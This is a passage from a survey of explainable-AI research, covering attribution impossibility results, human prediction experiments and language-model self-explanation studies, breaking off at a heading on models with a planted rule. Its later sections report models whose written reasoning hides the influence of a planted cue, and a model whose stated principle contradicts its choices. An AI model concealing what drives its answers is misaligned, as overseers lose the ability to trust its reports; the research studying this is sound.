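People often use attributions to infer how a model would respond if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot guarantee better inferences than random guessing.

An example with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

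$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=4x-3x^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A complete method has to distribute this whole difference among the features, so the only feature, x, gets an attribution of 1 in both models. If x increases to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1, while the output of g falls to 4.4 − 3.63 = 0.77. Someone who saw only the attribution could not tell whether the output would rise or fall, but the gradients at the input, 1 for f and −2 for g, would show the direction.

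An attribution of zero can also mislead. The model x − x² gives 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its feature gets no credit, yet its output falls as x rises above 1. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

**The conditions.** The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline examples μ:

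$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires that some baseline examples lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely there. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

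Dropping the baseline doesn't avoid the problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof. If a model outputs 7 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every attribution should be zero. But without a baseline, the attributions would have to add up to 7.

**The result.** The user has two hypotheses about the model near x, for instance that its output rises with income or that it falls, and chooses between them by any rule based on the attributions. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right among models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity its worst-case chance among models that fit the second. Then

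$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with one half for each. So does a rule that always picks the same hypothesis.

The proof shows that a model with any given behaviour near x can be made to have any attribution value by altering it only further away, where some of the baseline examples lie. A model that rises near x and one that falls can therefore have identical attributions. The rule must treat these two models alike, so whatever helps it with one hurts it with the other. A gradient avoids this problem for very small changes because it ignores everything far from x.

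Bilodeau and colleagues respond in two ways to the objection that this is a worst case and that training may never produce such awkward models. First, they take the family of models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, and prove that for x = 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models. Second, they test real networks, training ten on each of eight standard datasets, of which five are tables (one on credit approval) and three are image collections. To get the right answers, they vary one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and record the output.

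In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at finding both whether a feature should go up or down and whether it mattered at all. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. No method did noticeably better than chance on images, but those tests treated each pixel as a feature, and few people use a saliency map to learn about a single pixel.

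**The remedy** is to state the question precisely and put it to the model. A loan officer who wants to know whether a higher income would help can enter a higher income and look at the score. For the question of whether a feature affects the output within a distance δ, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries n random values. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size ε or more with probability at least

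$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a detection rate of 92%. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 tries for a rate above 90%. The officer also needs access to the model, which a rejected applicant rarely has.

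### What the reader has to know already

The theorem leaves open whether an explanation could help someone who knows more about the model. Günther and colleagues study this for tabular data in a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026. They compare the models a person could consider possible after seeing only the prediction with those still possible after also seeing the explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that was possible given the prediction alone.

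Their answer depends on how complicated the person knows the model to be:

| Explanation | Informative if | Uninformative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope has a known limit and cannot change faster than a known rate | Differentiable models in general |
| SHAP | The model is a decision tree of limited depth | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, any example | The model is a decision tree of limited depth | Trees of any depth, continuous models |
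| Counterfactual, nearest example | Always, for the classes studied | None of those classes |

The nearest counterfactual is special because it shows that the model declines every application closer to the applicant's than the closest approved one. In practice, search programs look for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so this advantage is lost. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the complex models in the table.

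The loan formula shows how background knowledge can help with prediction. Suppose the officer knows that the score is a constant plus multiples of income, debt and their product, but does not know the constant or the three multipliers. One applicant's score and two slopes give three equations, and the score of another applicant who differs in both income and debt gives the fourth. The officer can then calculate every future score, but could not be sure of any of them without knowing the model's form.

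Günther and colleagues do not conclude that explanations are useless. A programmer looking for bugs can treat one as a hint and check it, but a person contesting a decision may have no way to check. They describe informativeness as a minimum requirement, because an explanation may rule out only possibilities that are of no interest.

Correlated features cause problems for attributions even in simple models. If salary and tax paid carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. If the lender retrains and gets the second model, a faithful ranking of the features must change, so a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation, where "complete" means that it ranks every feature above or below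 every other. It proposes averaging attributions over many models and accepting ties between features that carry the same information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also shows that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring such features as a group.

### Do higher scores mean more useful explanations?

These limits concern what an explanation can guarantee, but people might still do better with explanations that score well. The early evidence was discouraging. According to Baer and colleagues, Nguyen and co-workers found no relationship in 2021 between automatic scores and how well people and a model classified images together. Participants often succeeded even when the heat map marked the wrong place, probably because they could recognise the picture themselves. Colin and co-workers likewise found no clear link between automatic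 scores and how well people predicted the model's output.

Neither result is conclusive. Both teams compared existing methods, whose maps differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness, and the differences in score were often small. Baer and colleagues varied correctness directly to isolate its effect.

Each curve was a random walk of 200 points, with a peak or a valley 30 points wide added at a random place. A simulated classifier labeled the curve A if a peak had been added and B if a valley had. Since random walks have peaks and valleys of their own, the added one was hard to spot, but a heat map marked its position. The map did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve and work out the rule.

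The 200 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw maps from one of four groups, in which the marked region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the classifier's answer on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Could name the right pattern |
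|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Large errors in the explanation reduced accuracy, which was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7 to 22 points). The drop between 100% and 85% overlap could have been due to chance. Between 70% and 55% overlap, Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more, but accuracy had little room to fall because the group at 70% was already close to guessing.

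The averages don't show how much the participants differed. With perfect maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others scored near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. Correct maps therefore made success possible but not likely. When asked what pattern the classifier used, some people described only the coloured areas, so they may never have realised they should look at the curve underneath.

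This is good evidence that correctness can affect usefulness, but it does not validate the usual automatic scores. Baer and colleagues measured correctness as overlap with a known region, but no such region is available for real models, and deletion tests may rank the same maps differently. Every participant also saw a map, so the experiment cannot show how much even the perfect maps helped compared with no map. Nobody knows whether users would notice the difference when a developer's new method scores slightly higher than an old one.

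A newer kind of automatic score uses a language model as the rater. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, on eight qualities such as clarity, faithfulness and help with decisions. It rated them in four roles, from software developer to end user, and produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings. To check these ratings, Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 people to rate explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693.

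That figure rests on only four explanations. Each received an average rating for eight qualities, which makes 32 pairs of numbers. Pooling them can produce a high correlation even if the model's ratings don't separate good explanations from bad ones. This would happen if both people and the model gave every explanation high marks for clarity and low marks for revealing the inner workings of the AI being explained. The correlations for single qualities would show whether the model ranks explanations as people do, but each uses just four points, and they range from 1 for simplicity to −0.894 for help with decisions. Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory.

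Another weakness of the faithfulness ratings is that GPT-5.4 could not run the model to check the explanation. It was given the explanation, the name of the method and the type of model, so its ratings may partly reflect what people have written about SHAP and LIME. The ratings had almost no correlation with a deletion score (−0.127) but a strong one with how stable the attributions were under small changes to the input (up to 0.749). Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the second result may arise because SHAP is generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

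Even perfect agreement with human ratings would not show that an explanation helps anyone do a task. Baer and colleagues asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they did, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Across all four groups, ratings of the explanations correlated at most weakly with accuracy. A language model that reproduced such ratings exactly would measure how satisfied people felt. A developer would still have to test people to find out whether they could predict the classifier's output.

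## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

In several early prediction tests, people saw an explanation of the same input whose output they had to predict. Explanations often give the answer away. LIME, for instance, can come with the probability that the model assigned to its answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) presents a test that avoids this problem and several others. Later experiments have adopted parts of this test and tried to fix its weaknesses.

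### How the test works

Hase and Bansal trained one neural network to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another to predict from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then tried to predict the networks' answers.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the network's answers. They predicted the network's answers for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and then predicted the answers for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the correct answer, the network's answer and a slightly altered version of the input, and predicted the network's answer to the altered version. They did this first without explanations, then repeated the same items with explanations of the network's answers to the original inputs.

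The explanations never describe the inputs participants are tested on, so they cannot reveal the model's output. The round without explanations provides a baseline. Participants also have to make a prediction for every input, because a method that produces very narrow rules would look good if people could skip the inputs its rules don't cover.

The remaining control is the choice of inputs. The film-review network was right 81% of the time, so a careful reader could have predicted about 81% of its answers by ignoring the network and judging each review themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs on which the network was right half the time, which reduces the score for that strategy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the network's answer in half of the cases. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, deals with a similar problem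 by counting a prediction as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model has misidentified the bird.

### Five methods and 32 students

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with different data and a different method. In total, the participants gave 2,166 responses.

Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested Anchor, which finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that nearly guarantees the model's answer. Their decision-boundary method alters the input step by step until the answer flips. Their prototype method shows a typical example that the network treats as similar to the input. A composite explanation combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The left half groups the responses by type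 of data, and the right half groups the same responses by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
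| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the gains are statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11.25 points (p = .014, where p is the probability of a change at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032). The prototype method is not strictly post-hoc, because it replaces the last layer of the network with one that classifies inputs by their similarity to the prototypes.

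Even these two gains could be due to chance. If no explanation had any effect and the table's 20 comparisons were independent, two or more would still reach p < .05 about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because each response counts once in each half of the table, so the comparisons are not independent. A strict correction for 20 comparisons would require p < .0025, and neither gain comes close.

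The other 18 results do not show that the explanations failed, because a benefit large enough to matter could easily have gone undetected. For LIME on film reviews, for example, the interval runs from a loss of almost 9 points to a gain of more than 10. Hase and Bansal also urge caution because the intervals are so wide.

All five methods have a positive estimate in the counterfactual test, with an average of 6 points, while the average in the forward test is close to zero. Participants in the counterfactual test saw the explanation next to the item, but those in the forward test could not look at the explained examples while making predictions, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Practice might also account for some of the 6 points, since everyone did the round without explanations first and no group repeated the items without explanations. But participants in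 the forward test repeated their items too, and they did not improve. The weak forward results are therefore probably due partly to memory and not only to the explanations.

In some cases the explanation was clearly at fault. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated a garbled version that began "A teary film" as negative. Anchor explained the first rating with a rule based on the word "bittersweet", which didn't apply to the altered sentence because the word was missing. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, including the three that had changed, and nothing in those weights suggested that the rating would flip. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after participants had seen explanations.

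### Three image tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, changed the design to remove the effects of practice and memory. They assigned different people to each condition and let them look back at the training examples during the test. They also showed participants only the model's answers, not the correct ones. The participants were online workers who trained on 15 images in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images, shown without explanations.

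One group saw a placebo, a heat map of the parts of the picture that stand out visually, which a program computed without using the classifier. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer, ψ^(K) is the prediction of a person who has trained on K images with explanations, and ψ^(0) is the prediction of a person who has trained on the same images without explanations. A value of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit. The overall score combines the results for K = 5, 10 and 15. An improvement in accuracy from 50 to 60% and one from 80 to 96% both give a ratio of 1.2, although the first removes a fifth of the errors and the second removes four fifths.

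Each task had about 240 participants after screening, roughly 30 per group. In one, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which most people cannot do. The third used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong. Scores in bold are significantly better than those of the group without explanations.

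| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image in turn) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
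| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

GradCAM had the largest effect. In the last round of the husky task, people who had trained with it correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for people who had trained without explanations. The placebo didn't help in any task, so the benefit came from the information in the maps about the classifier, not from having a picture to look at. This evidence is better than Hase and Bansal's because it comes from separate groups and includes a placebo.

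No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is a limitation of attribution itself, because a map shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not what about that part matters. A viewer can guess the rule if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the shape, colour or size matters. They also found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

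However, that pattern comes from only three tasks, and the fox task also differed in other ways. The group without explanations predicted only about 60% of the classifier's answers, and 15 images may be too few to learn such a subtle distinction with any kind of explanation. A group with much longer training could have shown whether the problem was too little training or the maps.

Colin and colleagues also found that some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks. Simpler maps, judged by how well they compress as image files, were more useful in the husky task, but the leaf task showed no clear pattern. *Sparks of Explainability: Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, concludes that attribution maps are good enough to reveal a simple bias but ineffective in complex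 cases. Fel then develops methods that extract the visual concepts a network uses.

### More training, and a different task

Highlighted words have done worse than highlighted image regions. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) showed 30 online workers 60 film reviews each. The first 40 came with the model's answers and highlights, and the workers then predicted its answers for the other 20 without highlights. One group saw words chosen by LIME, another saw the words the network weighted most heavily internally (its "attention"), and a third saw random words. Half of the model's answers were wrong.

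The group with random highlights had the highest average accuracy, at 75%, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences were statistically significant. Judging from the reported p-values, with ten people per group, a difference would have had to be somewhere between 8 and 15 points to be significant. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from LIME. It also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any of the highlights helped.

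Pruthi and colleagues think people may need far more examples than such studies give them. Their main experiments used AI predictors instead of people, and the predictors learned more from some kinds of highlights when they trained on a thousand or more examples.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people much more experience with the model. Its 173 participants worked for about 90 minutes with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so they have little prior knowledge of it. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's answer and then edited the text to lower its confidence in that answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. The classifier's answer and confidence updated as they typed, so each participant saw its output on about 225 versions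 of the reviews.

Highlights appeared only on the 20 training reviews. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants did not have to remember for long what they had learned. The table shows the results for BERT, an early language model from Google. The guessing results cover all the reviews, because participants always guessed before seeing any highlights, while the editing results cover only the test reviews.

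| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Average fall in confidence (points) | Answers flipped by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | **23.6** | **31.6%** |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses about BERT's answers. But people who had seen the cue words could flip nearly a third of those answers, compared with an eighth for people without explanations. Arora and colleagues found the cue words by training a simple linear model to imitate BERT and taking the 20 words it associated most strongly with each answer.

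The cue words' failure to improve guessing is due more to the task than to the explanation. To guess the classifier's answer, a person has to weigh all the words in a review against each other, but to lower its confidence, they only need to know a few words that push it toward the other answer. A list of words is also particularly well suited to editing, so the editing result does not show that people understood BERT in general.

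LIME and Integrated Gradients improved neither guessing nor editing on the test reviews. About half of participants' first edits changed words in the most highlighted fifth, far more than if they had edited at random, so inattention is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. Integrated Gradients helped people edit while the highlights were visible, but not after they were removed. Both methods describe one review at a time, and participants apparently did not turn those descriptions into rules for new reviews.

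Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier whose word weights they could show exactly. Participants who saw the weights correctly guessed 54.5% of its answers, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. Their advantage in editing was about 3 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Errors in the explanation cannot account for these small differences, since the weights were the model's own.

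### When people can see the whole model

Readable models are a useful comparison for post-hoc explanations, which can at best be as accurate as the model's own formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 1,250 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. For ordinary apartments, all the versions predicted the same prices, so only the presentation differed.

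Participants who saw the two weights of the small model predicted its prices much more accurately than the other groups. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than the others, according to a later analysis of the first two experiments. The eight weights described the model exactly, but they apparently gave people too much to work through.

Being able to predict the small model did not lead people to use its advice better. After guessing the model's price, people saw the price it had actually predicted and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. But people who saw the small model's two weights followed it no more closely than people using the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs.

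Seeing the weights also did not help people correct a bad prediction. One apartment had three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and overpriced the apartment at $1.5 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not, a form of overreliance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

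In a third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the effect disappeared. A fourth experiment again showed the model from the start, and the effect returned, except among people who got a message pointing out the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of features. The harm depends on how the system presents the information. The lack of benefit on ordinary apartments was more consistent and appeared in each of the first three experiments.

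### Feeling able to predict

Asking people whether an explanation helped is quicker and much easier than testing their predictions, but the two methods can give different results. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite explanation received the highest ratings, although the composite had no clear effect on how accurately participants predicted the system's output.

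The ratings did not predict which answers participants would get right in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and the range was almost the same for income records. These results do not rule out a substantial link, such as a gain of 5 points for each step on the scale.

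A rating of an explanation may also be too loosely related to prediction. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure directly how predictable a system seems. Its six statements include "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They started with 60 candidate statements, revised them with experts and online workers, and checked the shortlist with 200 people who judged an invented system for classifying shapes.

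They then tested another 200 people with a working classifier that adds up a positive or negative score for each word in a restaurant review. It makes systematic mistakes, such as treating "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples of its answers and then predicted its answers for new sentences. Of the eight groups of 25, two saw no explanations, two saw heat maps and two saw bar charts. One group in each pair could also try out their own sentences on the classifier. The remaining two groups saw no explanations and used versions of the classifier with random noise in the word scores.

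Heat maps made the system seem more predictable than bar charts did, although both showed the same numbers. The format had no detectable effect on how many answers people predicted correctly. Noise led participants to make more wrong predictions, but they did not find the system less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own judgement of each sentence's mood and overestimated how well they understood the classifier.

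The explanations in this experiment were accurate, because the classifier simply added up word scores. But they showed only how much each word mattered, not whether it counted as positive or negative, so a participant would have trouble working out why "Wasn't good..." was classified as positive. This may be one reason the explanations did not improve predictions. The groups of 25 may also have been too small for a moderate benefit to show.

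After controlling for the other measurements, people who found the system more predictable got somewhat more predictions right, but people who trusted it more got fewer right. Without these controls, the correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. The questionnaire is therefore most useful alongside a prediction test, where it can help identify overconfident users.

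### Written explanations

Attributions leave the reader to work out what a highlighted word or region means, but a written explanation can state a reason directly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. One kind of alteration would turn "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. Participants were instructed to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

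People predicted more accurately when they also had GPT-4's explanation, whether it was step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer. Most experiments with highlighted words have had less encouraging results. The improvement fits Colin and colleagues' suggestion that people need to know what feature the model responds to, as well as where in the input it is.

The written explanations may have helped mainly by supplying facts. If an explanation says that cheetahs are slower than most cars, a reader can easily predict the model's answer about sports cars, even if the model did not use that fact to answer the original question. Such an explanation helps with closely related questions but might not help with less similar ones. The human part of the study also covered only 50 original questions, each with seven altered versions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026)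 notes that experiments with people are hard to scale up. Researchers have increasingly replaced the participants with language models.

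## Experiments in which an AI system predicts a model's behaviour

Researchers can collect far more predictions from language models than from volunteers. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from their students, while Mayne and colleagues collected roughly 400,000 pairs of predictions from language models, with one prediction in each pair made with an explanation and the other without. Researchers can also clear a language model's memory between questions, so practice and forgetting, which complicated the tests with students, need not affect the results.

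The results of these experiments may not apply to people. An explanation that helps a language model may be too long for a person to use, and one that a strong model doesn't need might still help a person who knows less. An explanation may also raise a language model's prediction score by correcting mistakes that people wouldn't make.

### Checking AI predictors against people

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran the first counterfactual tests on explanations that language models write freely. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

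For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Let C be the set of questions for which it implied an answer, h(x) the implied answer and o(x) the model's actual answer. The precision of the explanation is then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x)=o(x)\big]$$

The judging was slow and often subjective. According to one explanation, monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Some people thought this implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model would presumably compare lifespans, while others thought it implied nothing about turtles. The annotators had to get 9 of 11 questions right in an entrance exam, and three of them judged each item.

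Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 could judge in place of people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, people agreed with each other at 0.50 and GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49. On a task about which of two replies readers prefer, the figures were 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but on the preference task that is a low standard. GPT-3 did much worse on both tasks.

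The explanations of general-knowledge answers had a precision of 77 to 84%, depending on the model and on whether it wrote the explanation before or after its answer. Precision had almost no correlation (0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how well anyone could predict the answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80% on yes-or-no questions could mean that the answers were easy to guess.

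### Self-explanations of decisions about records

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline of predictions made without an explanation. They turned records from six public datasets into short descriptions and asked 18 language models for a yes-or-no decision about each one, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. A seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The models explained every decision. A predictor then saw the description, the model's answer and a similar case, and predicted the model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. Five language models served as predictors.

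For the six datasets of records, the similar case was a real record that differed in at most two features. Automatic editing can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, and a model's answers to such cases would reveal little about its normal behaviour.

Explanations from Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised average accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. The normalised gain, which is the share of the remaining errors that the explanations removed, is

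$$ \frac{0.8144-0.7118}{1-0.7118}=0.356$$

All 18 models produced explanations that helped on average. The improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11.0 to 36.5%.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (smallest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (largest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
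| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, larger models did no better. Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, so the gain from the model's explanations was a little under half the maximum possible.

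An explanation usually reveals the answer it explains, and knowing that answer helps predict the model's answer to a new case. To control for this leakage, Mayne and colleagues showed the predictor the original answer both with and without the explanation, so the explanation could help only by adding other information. The explanations also helped compared with a baseline in which the predictor saw only the new case.

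In a harder test, each model's self-explanation was replaced with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible argument for the answer were enough, the replacements should work equally well. Across the five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3), self-explanations had a normalised gain of 30 to 36%, compared with 28 to 33% for the replacements. Mayne and colleagues attribute this small but consistent advantage, which ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points, to models' privileged knowledge of themselves.

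By the same figures, about nine tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. That share of the benefit is useful for prediction but is poor evidence that models report their own reasoning. Different models may weigh the features of a patient or an employee similarly, which would let one model explain another's decision fairly well.

The explanations also reduced the predictors' bias towards expecting the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12 to 20% with one. The bias may arise because seeing two nearly identical records suggests that the difference between them must matter. The two strongest predictors were less biased and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their normalised gain was also lower, at just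 under a quarter compared with about a third. Nobody has measured whether people share the bias, so the gain for people could be smaller or larger.

**Misleading explanations.** In 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The 6 to 15% includes any cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, so it probably overstates how often explanations cause wrong predictions.

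The averages also combine topics with very different results. The normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%.

### Training models to be predictable

If explanations can be scored by how well they support predictions, developers can also train models on that score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They inserted a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", into a question. A second language model then read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue.

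Training rewarded reasoning that led the predictor to a correct prediction. The reasoning therefore had to report the cue's influence when the cue had changed the model's answer, and claim no influence when it hadn't. If the reasoning misled the predictor, the model rewrote it, with up to ten attempts. The training discouraged the model only from hiding the professor's influence, not from following the professor.

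Plain accuracy is a poor score for this test. The cues that Hase and Potts kept for testing changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, only 16% of the time, so a predictor that always expected no change would be right 84% of the time. They used the geometric mean of two rates instead, the share of changed answers that the predictor identifies and the share of unchanged answers that it identifies:

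$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{share of changes found}\times\text{share of non-changes found}}$$

A predictor that always predicts no change scores zero on this measure. Training raised the score by 35 points. In a separate experiment with more varied related questions, such as ones about a different substance or with "most" replaced by "least", training improved accuracy by only 2 points. The improvement on cues also did not carry over to cues against an answer. The varied questions were difficult because Hase and Potts deliberately selected ones on which the predictor's own answer differed from the model's. Even so, success with planted cues is weak evidence that a model can explain its behaviour in general.

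### Models with a planted rule

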